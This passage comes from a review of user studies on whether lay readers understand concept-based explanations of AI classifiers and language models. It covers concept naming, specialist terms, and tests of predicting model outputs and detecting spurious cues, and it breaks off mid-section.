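| Source of the name | Mean fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| The language model | 3.98 |
| Other participants | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

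The language model's names beat human names by only 0.22 points when the word list was muddled, but by more than 0.5 when the list was clearer. Madsen and colleagues argue that if the model were only writing fluent names, its advantage would have been about the same regardless of the list. This pattern is decent evidence that the names describe something real in the text. It is weaker evidence that the model names concepts better than people do, because the model had seen 50 to 100 of the tags for each group, which are almost names already, while the people had only the word list.

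The study also does not establish that lay readers understand the names. Madsen and colleagues call the raters "human annotators" and do not describe their backgrounds. They acknowledge that some raters may have lacked the expertise that some concepts need, and 38% of the full list falls under science.

The raters also had an easier job than someone reading an explanation, because they saw the evidence and judged whether a name fitted it. A reader usually gets only the name and has to work out what it covers. A rater might accept "missing pet" for a list that includes "leash" and "collar" without knowing whether the concept also covers a stolen horse. Names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72, close to the middle of the scale, so someone who saw only the borrowed name, with no better one beside it, might not object.

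Agreement among readers does not show that they understood a concept as intended, either. *ConEx* (2026) had 58 participants describe image concepts in one or two words and treated similar descriptions as a sign that people interpreted a concept consistently. But if everyone had described Müller's photos of people in blue jeans as "person", their descriptions would have matched while leaving out the jeans.

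Even a name that everyone reads as intended can misdescribe the model. The word lists came from passages that carried the concept's tag, so a good fit shows only that the name suits those passages, not that Steerling-8B's score for the concept tracks what the name describes. Madsen and colleagues check this separately by having an AI model compare each name with the words that the concept makes Steerling-8B more likely to produce.

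*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives an example of a concept name that is clear but slightly wrong. It examined 36 sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's activations into many separate components, and looked for concepts such as "starts with the letter b". The learned concept roughly matched the human one in only 5% of the 936 combinations of autoencoder and letter. It was usually closer to "has this letter near the start".

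The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) reports that researchers test concept names on people less often in work on models' internal components than in related research on language.

### Specialist terms

Medical and wildlife models often use expert vocabulary, which lay readers may not share. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports one study with experts and one with lay people. In the expert study, a concept bottleneck model assessed skin conditions from 22 clinical concepts, with names such as "plaque" and "scale". This study did not test whether lay readers understand such terms, because its 12 participants were doctors, consultants or trainees with expertise in dermatology.

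The 104 people in the lay study never saw those terms. They were mostly university staff and students, and they played blackjack with advice from a different concept bottleneck model. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card, which anyone who knows the rules can check. The study was designed to test whether these models help people make decisions, and it did not test how a patient would understand "plaque".

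Most people don't know a term like "seborrhoeic keratosis", so a patient can tell that she needs to look it up. "Scale" and "plaque" are familiar words, so she has no obvious reason to look them up. To a dermatologist, scale is flaking skin and a plaque is a raised, flattish patch, but a patient may think of the size of the mark or of something on her teeth. In the kind of quiz that Small and colleagues proposed, patients should answer "don't know" more often for the unfamiliar term and make more confident errors on the familiar ones. If so, a developer who screens a list only for difficult words will miss the familiar words that patients misunderstand, which are more dangerous.

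Replacing an expert's term works best when an everyday word refers to the same visible thing. Birders call the stripe above a bird's eye the supercilium, but the sparrow study's "yellow eyebrow" helps people find it, even though birds don't have eyebrows. The terms in Koh and colleagues' arthritis model are harder to translate. A patient would understand roughly what bone spurs are if they were called "bony growths", but she still might not be able to find one on an x-ray. Whether people can recognise listed concepts in an image is a separate question from whether they know the words.

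### Do examples and definitions fix a meaning?

A developer can also keep the name and add examples or a short description to explain it. Which addition helps depends on how readers misread the name. Five snippets of people walking on railway tracks, shown without a name, fit "person", "person on tracks" and "person walking on tracks" equally well, and more snippets of the same kind would not help readers choose. If the AI also includes someone sitting on the tracks, adding that example rules out "person walking on tracks". If it excludes someone walking down a street, adding that counterexample rules out "person". The phrase "person on the tracks, whatever they are doing" rules out both readings, provided it is true of the model.

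Research on how people learn categories gives some support to using varied examples. *Contextual diversity during word learning through reading benefits generalisation of learned meanings* reports that people apply a new word more successfully in new contexts if they have met it in varied ones, although it acknowledges mixed results across similar studies. According to a review of earlier work that accompanies *NewAbstractConcepts*, a database of abstract concepts and examples of them, varying the surface details of maths problems helped experts apply what they had learned, but novices did better with examples that looked alike. Lay readers are novices, so they might do best with a few similar examples first and more surprising ones afterwards. This suggestion extrapolates from maths problems and made-up words, so it needs to be tested on concept explanations.

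With an AI model, it also matters where the examples come from. Photos that people labelled "crosswalk" show what those people meant by the word, while photos that strongly activate the unit named "crosswalk" show what the unit responds to. If the photos that activate the unit include striped blinds, a reader can see that the name is too narrow. Examples from the model can therefore guard against both a misreading and a bad name, as long as nobody removes the odd ones. *Gated Concept Adapters* uses this kind of evidence to name a text model's concepts. It chooses the names only after training, from phrases and passages associated with the concepts, and then checks whether that evidence supports each name. In separate experiments, it alters a concept to test whether the model's prediction depends on it.

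Definitions have had less scrutiny. Each concept that Madsen and colleagues named also has a one-sentence description, but their raters scored only the short names, so the results do not show how much the descriptions add. A definition can also be ambiguous. If "cluttered" means "containing too many objects", readers will disagree about how many is too many. Definitions are most useful when they give a criterion that readers can check for themselves. A lender could write "missed payments: loan instalments more than 30 days late in the past two years", and an applicant who once forgot an electricity bill would know that it doesn't count.

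## Can lay readers predict a model's output or spot what it relies on?

A loan applicant who knows what her lender means by "missed payments" may still be unable to predict whether the lender's model would refuse her neighbour, or to tell whether it also uses postcodes. Researchers have tested both abilities, but the best-known experiments, published in 2021 and 2022, gave conflicting results. All of them used image classifiers. In one, people who had studied concept explanations predicted a classifier's output correctly 94% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had studied the same kind of photos without explanations. In another, people given concept explanations did worse than random guessing at identifying what a classifier relied on.

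### Predicting scenes from a checklist

The bedroom formula comes from a 2022 paper in which Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested how well people could use such formulas. Their 125 participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. On average, they rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of a few ideas and knowing the basics, so most were probably lay readers.

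Each participant saw photos and tried to say which of four scenes the classifier had predicted. The scenes had letters instead of names, so knowing what a bedroom looks like didn't help. Three groups had formulas with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They ticked every concept they could see in the photo, and the web page added up the weights and showed a total for each scene. A fourth group had ten example photos for each scene instead of concepts. The 32-concept group had 50 people, and the others had 25 each.

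| Explanation | Share of the concepts present that people ticked | Median time per photo | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photos | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy from the boxes participants ticked, counting the scene with the highest total as the participant's prediction. They did not use the scene that participants chose at the end of each photo. A participant who had no idea what the weights meant could therefore score 100% by ticking the right boxes, so these figures are not scores on a forward prediction test, although they look like them.

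The practice photo in the instructions shows how someone can mispredict the model's output by overlooking an object, without misunderstanding the model. The photo contains a wall, a floor and a person. Someone who ticks all three gets totals of 6.44 for Scene 1 and 4.22 for Scene 3, so she predicts Scene 1. If she overlooks the floor, the totals become 4.81 and 6.46, and she predicts Scene 3.

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photos for which the formula, given the correct ticks, picked the same scene as the classifier, which also removed any chance of catching an unfaithful explanation. Outside the experiment the two sometimes disagree, so in that respect the accuracy figures make concept explanations look better than they are. In another respect the figures make them look worse, because many systems report which concepts they have found, so the reader does not have to search the photo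 for them.

The comparison with example photos is also uneven, because the 60.0% comes from people's own choices while the other figures are calculated from their ticks. The groups were small too. If the spreads reported by Ramaswamy and colleagues are differences between participants, the 4.8-point advantage of 8 concepts over examples has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The true difference could plausibly lie between 10 points in favour of the examples and 20 points in favour of the concepts. Their conclusion that concepts offer "little to no advantage" over examples therefore fairly describes the averages, but the study doesn't establish that it holds for the two forms of explanation in general.

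### Where the limit of 32 concepts comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend that explanations use no more than 32 concepts, which they describe as the upper bound on what people can handle. The checklist results support only the vaguer claim that people take longer and miss more concepts when the list is longer. They show no threshold at 32, which was the longest list in the task. Accuracy hardly changed from 8 concepts to 32, probably because a long formula has many small weights, and overlooking one rarely changes which scene scores highest.

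The rest of the support comes from a question about preferences. Participants saw a bar chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the classifier, and chose the length they preferred. 33% chose 16, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64, leaving 12% for 4. So 73% wanted 16 concepts or fewer, which would support a limit of 16 just as well. The answers also depend on the chart, since few people would have asked for 32 concepts if four had explained the classifier almost perfectly.

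Keeping lists short is still reasonable, since people disliked the long ones and checked them badly. The group with 32 concepts did five photos each instead of ten because the full set had proved too long and overwhelming. But nobody has shown that readers can understand a model with 32 concepts but not one with 40.

### Finding out what a model relies on

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, asked people to say which features a classifier used. To mark the answers, they needed to know which features it really used, which is hard to establish with ordinary photos. They therefore invented two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky has a pair of legs tucked in towards the middle of its body, and Stretchy has them pushed outwards. A program called Two4Two draws the animals and can change their legs, colour, block shape,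 posture or background without changing anything else.

The researchers then planted two biases in the training images. When the legs were in an in-between position that fit either type, Stretchies tended to be red and Peekies blue, so a classifier could do better by using colour. When the legs clearly showed the type, Stretchies tended to have round blocks and Peekies square ones. Block shape added no information to what the legs already provided, but the classifier could still learn to rely on it.

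After training the model, Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and recorded how the output changed. Changing the legs flipped the label for 41.7% of images, compared with 7.1% for the animal's colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background. They also measured whether the score moved in a predictable direction, from 0 (random) to 1 (completely predictable). This second measure matters because the background flipped almost as many labels as block shape but pushed the score in no consistent direction. They counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

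The 240 participants came from Prolific, spoke fluent English and had academic degrees. They watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and the explanation they were about to use, and had to pass quizzes on them. Sixt and colleagues assigned 80 people at random to each of three displays:

- a grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy;
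- counterfactuals, in which each row showed one animal altered step by step until the classifier changed its mind;
- concepts, in which each row showed five images with the parts that matched an unnamed concept highlighted.

Participants marked each attribute as relevant or irrelevant and earned a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The figures below cover 192 people and exclude those whose written answers showed a serious misunderstanding or a lack of effort.

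| Attribute | Direction of its effect (0 = random, 1 = predictable) | Right answer | Grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 0.93 | Relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal's colour | 0.75 | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 0.31 | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 0.01 | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 0.00 | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
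| All five | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The plain grid did about as well as the counterfactuals, and both did far better than the concepts. But the grid's readers found the block shape more often than the colour, even though the classifier relied more on colour. They had noticed which features tended to go with each label, and shape was easier to see. If the classifier had ignored shape, the images would still have shown round Stretchies and square Peekies, and the grid would probably have misled the same people who scored 93%.

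Many participants' written answers showed that they expected a relevant feature to have no exceptions. This misreading occurred with all three displays. One participant ruled out colour because there were blue animals of both kinds, and most people who reasoned like this missed the colour bias. Those who thought in terms of "more likely" did better. Similarly, a loan applicant who hears that a friend with missed payments got a loan might conclude that missed payments don't count, when they can lower the chance of a loan without ruling it out.

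The counterfactuals misled some people because they included a change that had little to do with the classifier's decision. When the program altered an animal to change the classifier's output, it also shifted the background slightly, by about a tenth as much as it changed the animal's colour. Of the 21 people who mentioned noticing this, 12 decided that the background was relevant, which was a sensible conclusion from what they saw.

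### Why the concept readers did worse than chance

A score of 32% is worse than guessing. Calling every attribute relevant would have scored 60%, and calling every attribute irrelevant would have scored 40%. The concept readers answered "relevant" 52% of the time, about as often as they would have by chance, but they tended to choose the wrong attributes. Of these readers, 81% called the background relevant and 68% the posture, while only 32% said so of colour or shape.

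The readers' general ability probably doesn't explain the concept group's lower score, because people from the same pool, with the same training, scored above 80% on the other two displays. Sixt and colleagues also removed 21 of the concept group's 80 members for poor or confused answers, compared with 9 from the grid group. This should have helped the concept group, since those who remained appeared to have understood the task.

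The concepts themselves correlated only weakly with the classifier's output. Sixt and colleagues split the activations at one layer, roughly halfway through the network, into ten components and kept the five that correlated best with the output, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.34. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line can predict from the other, so each concept accounted for only about 4% to 12% of the variation in the classifier's score. Even a reader who understood one of these concepts perfectly would have learned little about the classifier's decisions.

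The presentation made things worse. An animal's colour, legs and block shape all occupy the same part of the image, so highlighting that part cannot show a reader which of them matters. One participant recognised this, writing of the highlighted animals that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". Sixt and colleagues had predicted this problem before they collected any data. Another participant expected only the legs and part of the spine to light up if the legs mattered, but found the whole animal highlighted every time. Like many others, she wrongly took the lack of a precise highlight as evidence that the feature was irrelevant, but the display had no way to show the right answer.

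So the explanation was mainly at fault, though readers also drew conclusions from highlights that supported none. Naming the concepts might have helped, but no everyday word would fit a component that responded to a mixture of colour and posture. To separate the two problems, researchers could show one group the highlighted images and give another a plain, accurate list for the same classifier, such as "leg position, then colour, then block shape". The second group would presumably do very well, since the list nearly answers the questions. The result for unnamed, weakly related concepts therefore shouldn't count against a concept bottleneck model whose named scores determine its output.

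### Huskies, wolves and foxes

The more favourable results come from a test designed by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They treat the reader as a "meta-predictor" who learns to predict the model's output. In each of three rounds, participants study five images with the model's prediction for each, plus an explanation if their group gets one, and then predict the model's output for seven new images. Participants don't see explanations during the tests, because an explanation can give away the answer. For example, a heatmap that lit up the left side for "wolf" and the right side for "husky" would let people predict perfectly without learning anything about the model.

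Colin and colleagues used this test on 1,150 Mechanical Turk workers, with three image classifiers:

- One labelled dogs as huskies or wolves but actually went by the background, such as snow or grass. Half the examples were misclassified, so knowing what a wolf looks like was no use.
- Another sorted leaves into two plant families that untrained people cannot tell apart by the outline.
- The last labelled foxes as kit foxes or red foxes and also got half the examples wrong. Here the aim was to understand its failures.

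Their explanations were all heatmaps. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) then ran the same test on concept explanations. CRAFT breaks a network's activations into components and shows each component as a set of image pieces, without a name. It estimates how much a component matters by varying the component's strength and measuring how much the output changes. The full version also marks where each concept appears in a photo. Fel and colleagues compared CRAFT with Ghorbani and colleagues' earlier method, which groups pieces of photos. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds.

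| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best heatmap for that classifier | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| Ghorbani and colleagues' concepts | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, with locations marked | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The husky and wolf result is the best evidence in these experiments that people without special training can learn what a model does from a concept explanation. Participants applied what they had learned to new photos, without the explanation, and were nearly always right. They had almost certainly noticed that the classifier relied on the background, since nothing else explained its mistakes.

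Fel and colleagues summarise each result as a "utility" score, the accuracy with an explanation divided by the accuracy without one. CRAFT scores 1.53 for the dogs and 1.15 for the leaves. The scores are hard to compare because people started at 62% accuracy on the dogs and 75% on the leaves, which limits the scores to 1.62 and 1.33 respectively. People made 86% of the possible improvement on the dogs and 44% on the leaves. The leaf result is respectable, but the best heatmap did almost as well.

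None of the explanations helped with the foxes. People who had studied CRAFT's concepts did worse than those who had studied no explanation, scoring close to the 50% expected from guessing. Colin and colleagues theorized that heatmaps failed here because knowing that the ears matter doesn't tell people what to look for when the two kinds of animal have similar ears. Concepts should have fixed this by showing what the model responds to in that part of the image. Their failure suggests a limit of unnamed concepts in particular. A reader who can't see the difference between two fox ears in a photo may not see it between two sets of cropped fox ears either. A label such as "ears wider than the face" might help, if it accurately described what the model responds to.

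More faithful heatmaps would not necessarily have helped people more. Colin and colleagues used a standard test of faithfulness, removing the pixels each heatmap marked as important and measuring how far the model's score dropped. The heatmaps that did best on this test did not help people most, and on the dogs and leaves they tended to help less. One reason may be that the test is disputed, since a photo with holes in it is unlike anything the model saw in training. Another is that a faithful heatmap can be too intricate to learn from.

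Fel and colleagues evidently compared new participants with old ones, because their figures for people without an explanation, and for every heatmap, are identical to those Colin and colleagues had published a year earlier. The test's designers intended this reuse because it saves money, but it means that a difference between two batches of Mechanical Turk workers would look like an effect of the explanation. Such a difference could account for the 1-point lead over heatmaps on the leaves, but not for a gap of 33 points. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents CRAFT's results on this benchmark again, apparently from the same data, so it is not a second confirmation.

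Fel and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. They recruited 37 volunteers with no particular knowledge of computer vision and 36 experts in machine learning. Each saw five image pieces from one class and looked for the one that belonged to a different concept. Lay people found it 61% of the time and experts 70%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the method split a concept into narrower ones, the lay score rose to 67%. Readers can't learn from a set of pieces unless they see what the pieces have in common, and lay people failed to see it in about a third of cases. A success rate for the explanations may therefore average together some concepts that nearly everyone recognises and others that almost nobody does.

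### Cues that nobody has mentioned

Participants in all these tests had some idea of what to look for, and Sixt and colleagues even listed the five attributes to judge. Someone checking whether a model relies on a spurious cue usually has no such list. A spurious cue is something that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an x-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder situation, in which people don't know which cue to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

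They trained classifiers that followed such cues. A model counted as defective if adding the cue to an image it would otherwise have labelled differently made the model give the associated label more than 85% of the time. Then 200 people rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants saw TCAV scores, a heatmap, a list of influential training images, or only the classifier's predictions, and some had been told beforehand what kinds of spurious cue to expect. About half had trained a model before, so the results are not about lay readers. Lay readers would probably find the task at least as hard.

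Participants who saw only a defective classifier's predictions gave it a median rating of 4. Those who had been warned about possible cues and saw TCAV scores gave it a median of 2, and were the only group to clearly reject it. Among participants who had not been warned, the median was 3 for every kind of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanation methods works when the cue is unknown.

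That may be slightly too strong. Uninformed people with TCAV scores or heatmaps gave the sound classifier a 4 and the defective one a 3, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Something had apparently made the people with explanations uneasy. A recommendation is also an indirect sign of what people have noticed. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so someone could have spotted the cue and still given the defective classifier a 3 because it was usually right.

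However, TCAV cannot be expected to reveal an unknown cue, no matter who reads its output, because it scores only the concepts that an analyst has thought to test. If nobody collects examples of hospital tags, there is no score for "hospital tag". The cue might still have affected the scores for ordinary medical concepts, so Adebayo and colleagues compared those scores in sound and defective x-ray models. They could not statistically distinguish the two sets of scores, so even an attentive reader could not have used them to spot the defect. When the cue was a blurred background, TCAV failed to detect it even though "blur" was among the concepts tested.

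*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful about unknown cues and proposes a measure of how well different kinds of explanation can expose them. Such a measure can show that an explanation contains the information, but a test with people is still needed to find out whether anyone notices it.

### What could account for the conflict

The type of method does not explain why concepts worked for the wolves and failed for Peeky and Stretchy. Both CRAFT and Sixt and colleagues got unnamed concepts by breaking activations into components. But CRAFT ranks its components by how much the output changes when they change, whereas Sixt and colleagues chose theirs by correlation. How well the concepts are extracted clearly matters. In the same test on the husky classifier, with the same kind of display, people predicted 85% of outputs correctly with CRAFT's concepts alone and 71% with Ghorbani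 and colleagues'.

The cues also differed in kind. Snow is easy to recognise and name, and it was enough to explain the husky classifier's errors. In Two4Two, colour mattered mainly when the legs were ambiguous, so people who expect rules without exceptions will overlook it. Most models that affect people's lives are probably more like the Two4Two model than the husky classifier. A lender's model, for example, weighs several factors, and none of them decides every case.

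Forward prediction and feature identification also reward different knowledge. Suppose someone notices only that Stretchies have their legs out. She will predict most of the classifier's outputs correctly, because the legs dominate, and will look like an expert. Asked which attributes are relevant, she will be right about the legs, background and posture but wrong about colour and shape, for a score of 60%. Her wrong answers would show that she had missed the bias, so feature identification is the important test for a regulator looking for discrimination.

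The comparison groups also differed between studies, and all of them got some information about the model. Colin and colleagues showed participants without explanations five images per round with the model's predictions. Sixt and colleagues showed theirs 50 images sorted by the classifier's certainty, which teaches people much more. If Fel and colleagues had shown people 50 dogs sorted this way, many would surely have noticed that the animals most confidently classified as wolves were all standing in snow, and CRAFT's lead of 33 points would have shrunk. Only an experiment could show by how much, but it would be cheap, since Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one classifier at about $50.

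Ramaswamy and colleagues' result differs from the others for a simpler reason. Their participants spent most of their effort finding the concepts in the photo, and the web page did the calculations. The result is evidence that lay people overlook things in pictures when they have a long list to check, but it has little bearing on whether they could have predicted the classifier's output from the weights.

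The classifiers in these experiments are all old now, and most newer studies haven't tested whether people can predict a model's output or spot what it relies on. In Müller's railway experiments of 2025 and 2026, people rated an AI. Furby and colleagues' blackjack game (2025) and the sparrow study of 2026 measured the decisions people made with a model's help. Raters judged the concept names in the language model Steerling-8B but didn't try to predict what it would write.

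Predicting a language model's output would be harder. The husky classifier has only two possible outputs, so a participant who has noticed the snow knows nearly everything she needs to predict them. A language model has tens of thousands of candidates for each word, and she could not predict the next one from any list of concepts short enough to read. She might be able to predict something coarser, such as whether the model will refuse a request or recommend seeing a doctor.

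## What do readers infer that the explanation does not say?

A reader may correctly infer from an explanation that a classifier relies on snow, but also believe that it relies on snow in every photo or that it knows what a wolf is. The explanation supports neither belief. A quiz on the explanation's contents will not reveal these beliefs. To find them, researchers have to ask about unspecified information, which is anything a reader may want to know that the explanation leaves open, and see whether she says that she can't tell.

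Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, put such questions to 200 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific. Most were lay readers, since 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning algorithms. The models used seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether a person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. About half the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and the rest of a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions. The models were simple enough to rule out unfaithful explanations, as Small and colleagues had proposed.

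Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each for a different person and disease:

- feature importance, a chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall;
- a decision surface, a map of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the others stay fixed;
- a counterfactual, the smallest change to two measurements that would reverse one person's prediction;
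- model architecture, which lays out the model itself.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One was about information the explanation gave. For example, with the decision surface, a map of two measurements, participants judged whether raising a person's glucose to 135 and BMI to 36 would change the prediction, which they could read off the map. The other was about information the explanation didn't give, such as whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven measurements. The map showed only those two, so the right answer was "cannot infer".

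| Explanation | Right on stated information | Right on unspecified information | Unspecified claim (decision tree version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% | The two measurements shown are the most influential |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% | Raising BMI and age raises the predicted risk |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% | The two measurements shown are the most influential |
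| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% | Blood pressure mattered most for this person |

The approximate figures are estimated from the regression results that Xuan and colleagues report. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33% accuracy, and participants scored below that on three of the four unspecified claims.

### How much of the gap is reluctance?

"Cannot infer" was the right answer to all four questions about unspecified information and to none of the four about stated information. Participants who avoided that option, perhaps because it felt like giving up, would therefore have done well on the questions about stated information and badly on the others. Few participants would have expected "cannot infer" to be right for half the questions.

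Participants chose it 1.875 times out of eight on average, or 23% of the time. Someone who chose it at that rate without looking at the explanations, and split the other answers evenly between "true" and "false", would be right on 38% of the stated questions and 23% of the unspecified ones, a gap of 15 points. The actual averages were 64% and about 28%, a gap of 36 points. So a general reluctance to choose it could account for a good part of the gap, though probably not all.

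By the estimates above, participants chose "cannot infer" for about 28% of the questions where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong. If they had seen the limits of an explanation but disliked the option, they would have chosen it rarely and almost always correctly. They apparently had trouble telling the two kinds of question apart, and weren't just reluctant to choose "cannot infer". Xuan and colleagues argue from the low overall rate that people didn't use it as a lazy answer. That seems right, but it doesn't address whether people avoided the option.

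Making "true", "false" and "cannot infer" correct equally often would separate reluctance to answer "cannot infer" from misunderstanding. Researchers could show the same statement, such as "glucose and BMI influenced this person's result most", once with a chart of what influenced the person's result, which shows whether the statement is true, and once with a map of two measurements, which does not. Reluctance would lower the use of "cannot infer" with both explanations, so the difference in its use would show how well readers recognise when an explanation doesn't give the answer. That difference would be 100 points for a reader who always recognised this and about 9 for the participants here.

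Two other problems complicate the results. First, the test had no "don't know" option, although Small and colleagues had proposed keeping "don't know" separate from "can't say". A confused participant could choose "cannot infer" and get credit for recognising a limit. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature importance or decision surfaces, so some of the 39% may reflect confusion. Second, most people have heard that a high BMI goes with diabetes, so participants may have answered "true" from prior knowledge. The claim may even have been true of the model, in which case their mistake was to think that the chart showed it.

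Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their evidence for this is limited. They tested four kinds of explanation with one unspecified claim each, and only counterfactuals clearly differed from the rest. Model architecture was the hardest to understand and the decision surface the easiest, yet people recognised the limits of the first hardly more often than those of the second. People who did well on stated information were not reliably better or worse on unspecified information. The study supports a narrower conclusion, that understanding what an explanation says does little to stop people from reading too much into it.

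### Confidence in unsupported answers

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 72 for stated information and 67 for unspecified information. Compared with the share of answers they got right, they were overconfident by about 8 points on stated information and 39 on unspecified information.

On questions about information the explanation stated, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't, for all four kinds of explanation. On questions about information it left unspecified, people who correctly chose "cannot infer" were less confident than those who drew an unsupported conclusion, though this difference was statistically reliable only for feature importance and model architecture. Some of the difference may be an effect of the answer option, because people who are unsure are more likely to pick "cannot infer".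 Still, a developer who offered extra help to the least confident readers would miss many of those who needed it.

Psychologists call one form of this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in far more detail than they do. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for it in people reading explanations that present a single prediction as a sum, with each feature adding to or subtracting from the result. According to Xuan and colleagues, these readers overestimated what they had learned and drew conclusions about how the model behaves in general. The bedroom formula has the same additive form, so a reader who can follow the sum for one photo may feel she understands the classifier. To check, a researcher could ask her to rate her understanding, predict the labels of a few new photos, and then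 rate her understanding again.

Lay readers may be especially prone to this. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, cites research in which AI novices gained less from explanations than experts did but were more likely to feel satisfied without good reason.

### From glucose to beds

The results for glucose may not apply to concepts, because glucose is a measured value entered into the disease models, while a concept such as "bed" is not an input to a scene classifier.

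Errors caused by the form of an explanation should also occur when it ranks concepts instead of measurements, because both rankings leave the same questions unanswered. A concept bottleneck model is the closest match to the risk predictions, because its output depends on its concept scores much as those predictions depended on the seven measurements. When the explanation is a formula fitted to an already trained classifier, readers may also mistake the formula for the classifier itself.

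The percentages, however, depend on four particular explanations and the statements that went with them. Readers might read even more into concept explanations, because everyone knows a lot about beds and can use that knowledge to fill gaps. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a tool for exploring image classifiers, recommends concepts for non-experts because they are intuitive and require little knowledge of neural networks. If that ease encourages people to read too much into an explanation, it is also a drawback. On the other hand, readers can see for themselves whether a photo has a bed in it, which they can't do with glucose. A test with a "cannot infer" option would help settle this, but the best-known experiments on concept explanations, including those by Sixt and colleagues and by Fel and colleagues, didn't include one.

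### Conclusions that readers add

*Explanation Navigator*, a 2026 study by three of the same researchers, shows how readers reach unsupported conclusions. It began with interviews of nine people who had applied for a credit card before and had no formal training in machine learning. The participants studied explanations of a neural network's scores for people who wanted a higher credit limit, and answered questions that each explanation could only partly answer. When the information was missing, they rarely said so. Instead, they made an assumption about how the explanation worked and inferred an answer from that assumption.

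One explanation used curves to show how a single applicant's score would change as each factor varied, and all nine participants assumed that the same trends held for other applicants. A user of a bird app could overgeneralise from concepts in the same way. If the app identifies a crow by its "black wings", she may conclude that it uses the wings to identify every crow, when it may rely on the beak for a crow facing the camera.

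Another common mistake is to infer direction from importance. The feature importance charts in the 2023 study showed how much BMI mattered but not whether a higher BMI raised the predicted risk, and only about a fifth of participants recognised this. Showing whether each factor raised or lowered the score doesn't fully solve the problem. Four of the nine people interviewed saw which factors had lowered an applicant's score and thought this showed how to change them. One said of three such factors that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a factor can lower the score because its value is too high, as the number of loans might. A concept ranking like CRAFT's also measures how much the output changes, not in which direction. If "snow" ranked first for a classifier of huskies and wolves, readers would not know which animal it made the classifier more likely to predict.

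Readers may also mistake an association for a cause. If a formula for "kitchen" gives "window" a positive weight, a reader might expect that cropping the window out of a kitchen photo would lower the classifier's score for "kitchen". But the classifier may be responding to the tap below the window. Neither study tested for this mistake, so it is unclear how often lay readers make it.

The same goes for the belief that an unlisted concept is an unused one. If an explanation for "beach" lists sand and sea, a reader may decide that the sunbathers made no difference, when they were left out because the probe dataset had no label for people. In the 2023 study, a similar conclusion was correct. The decision tree used only three of the seven measurements, the chart showed each measurement's overall importance, and participants were right if they agreed that insulin played no part. Someone used to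 complete charts like that could easily be misled by an incomplete list of concepts.

Human words can also lead readers to assume that an AI reasons like a person. A person who calls a room a bedroom because of the bed knows that people sleep in beds. A reader who is told that a classifier labelled a photo "bedroom" because of a bed may expect it to accept a room with a mattress on the floor and to reject a furniture showroom, but neither expectation follows from the explanation.

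### Why a bed suggests a mind

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) attribute that expectation to people making sense of machines' behaviour with the everyday ideas they use for one another. These folk concepts cover how someone saw the situation, what made them see it that way, and what else affected the outcome.

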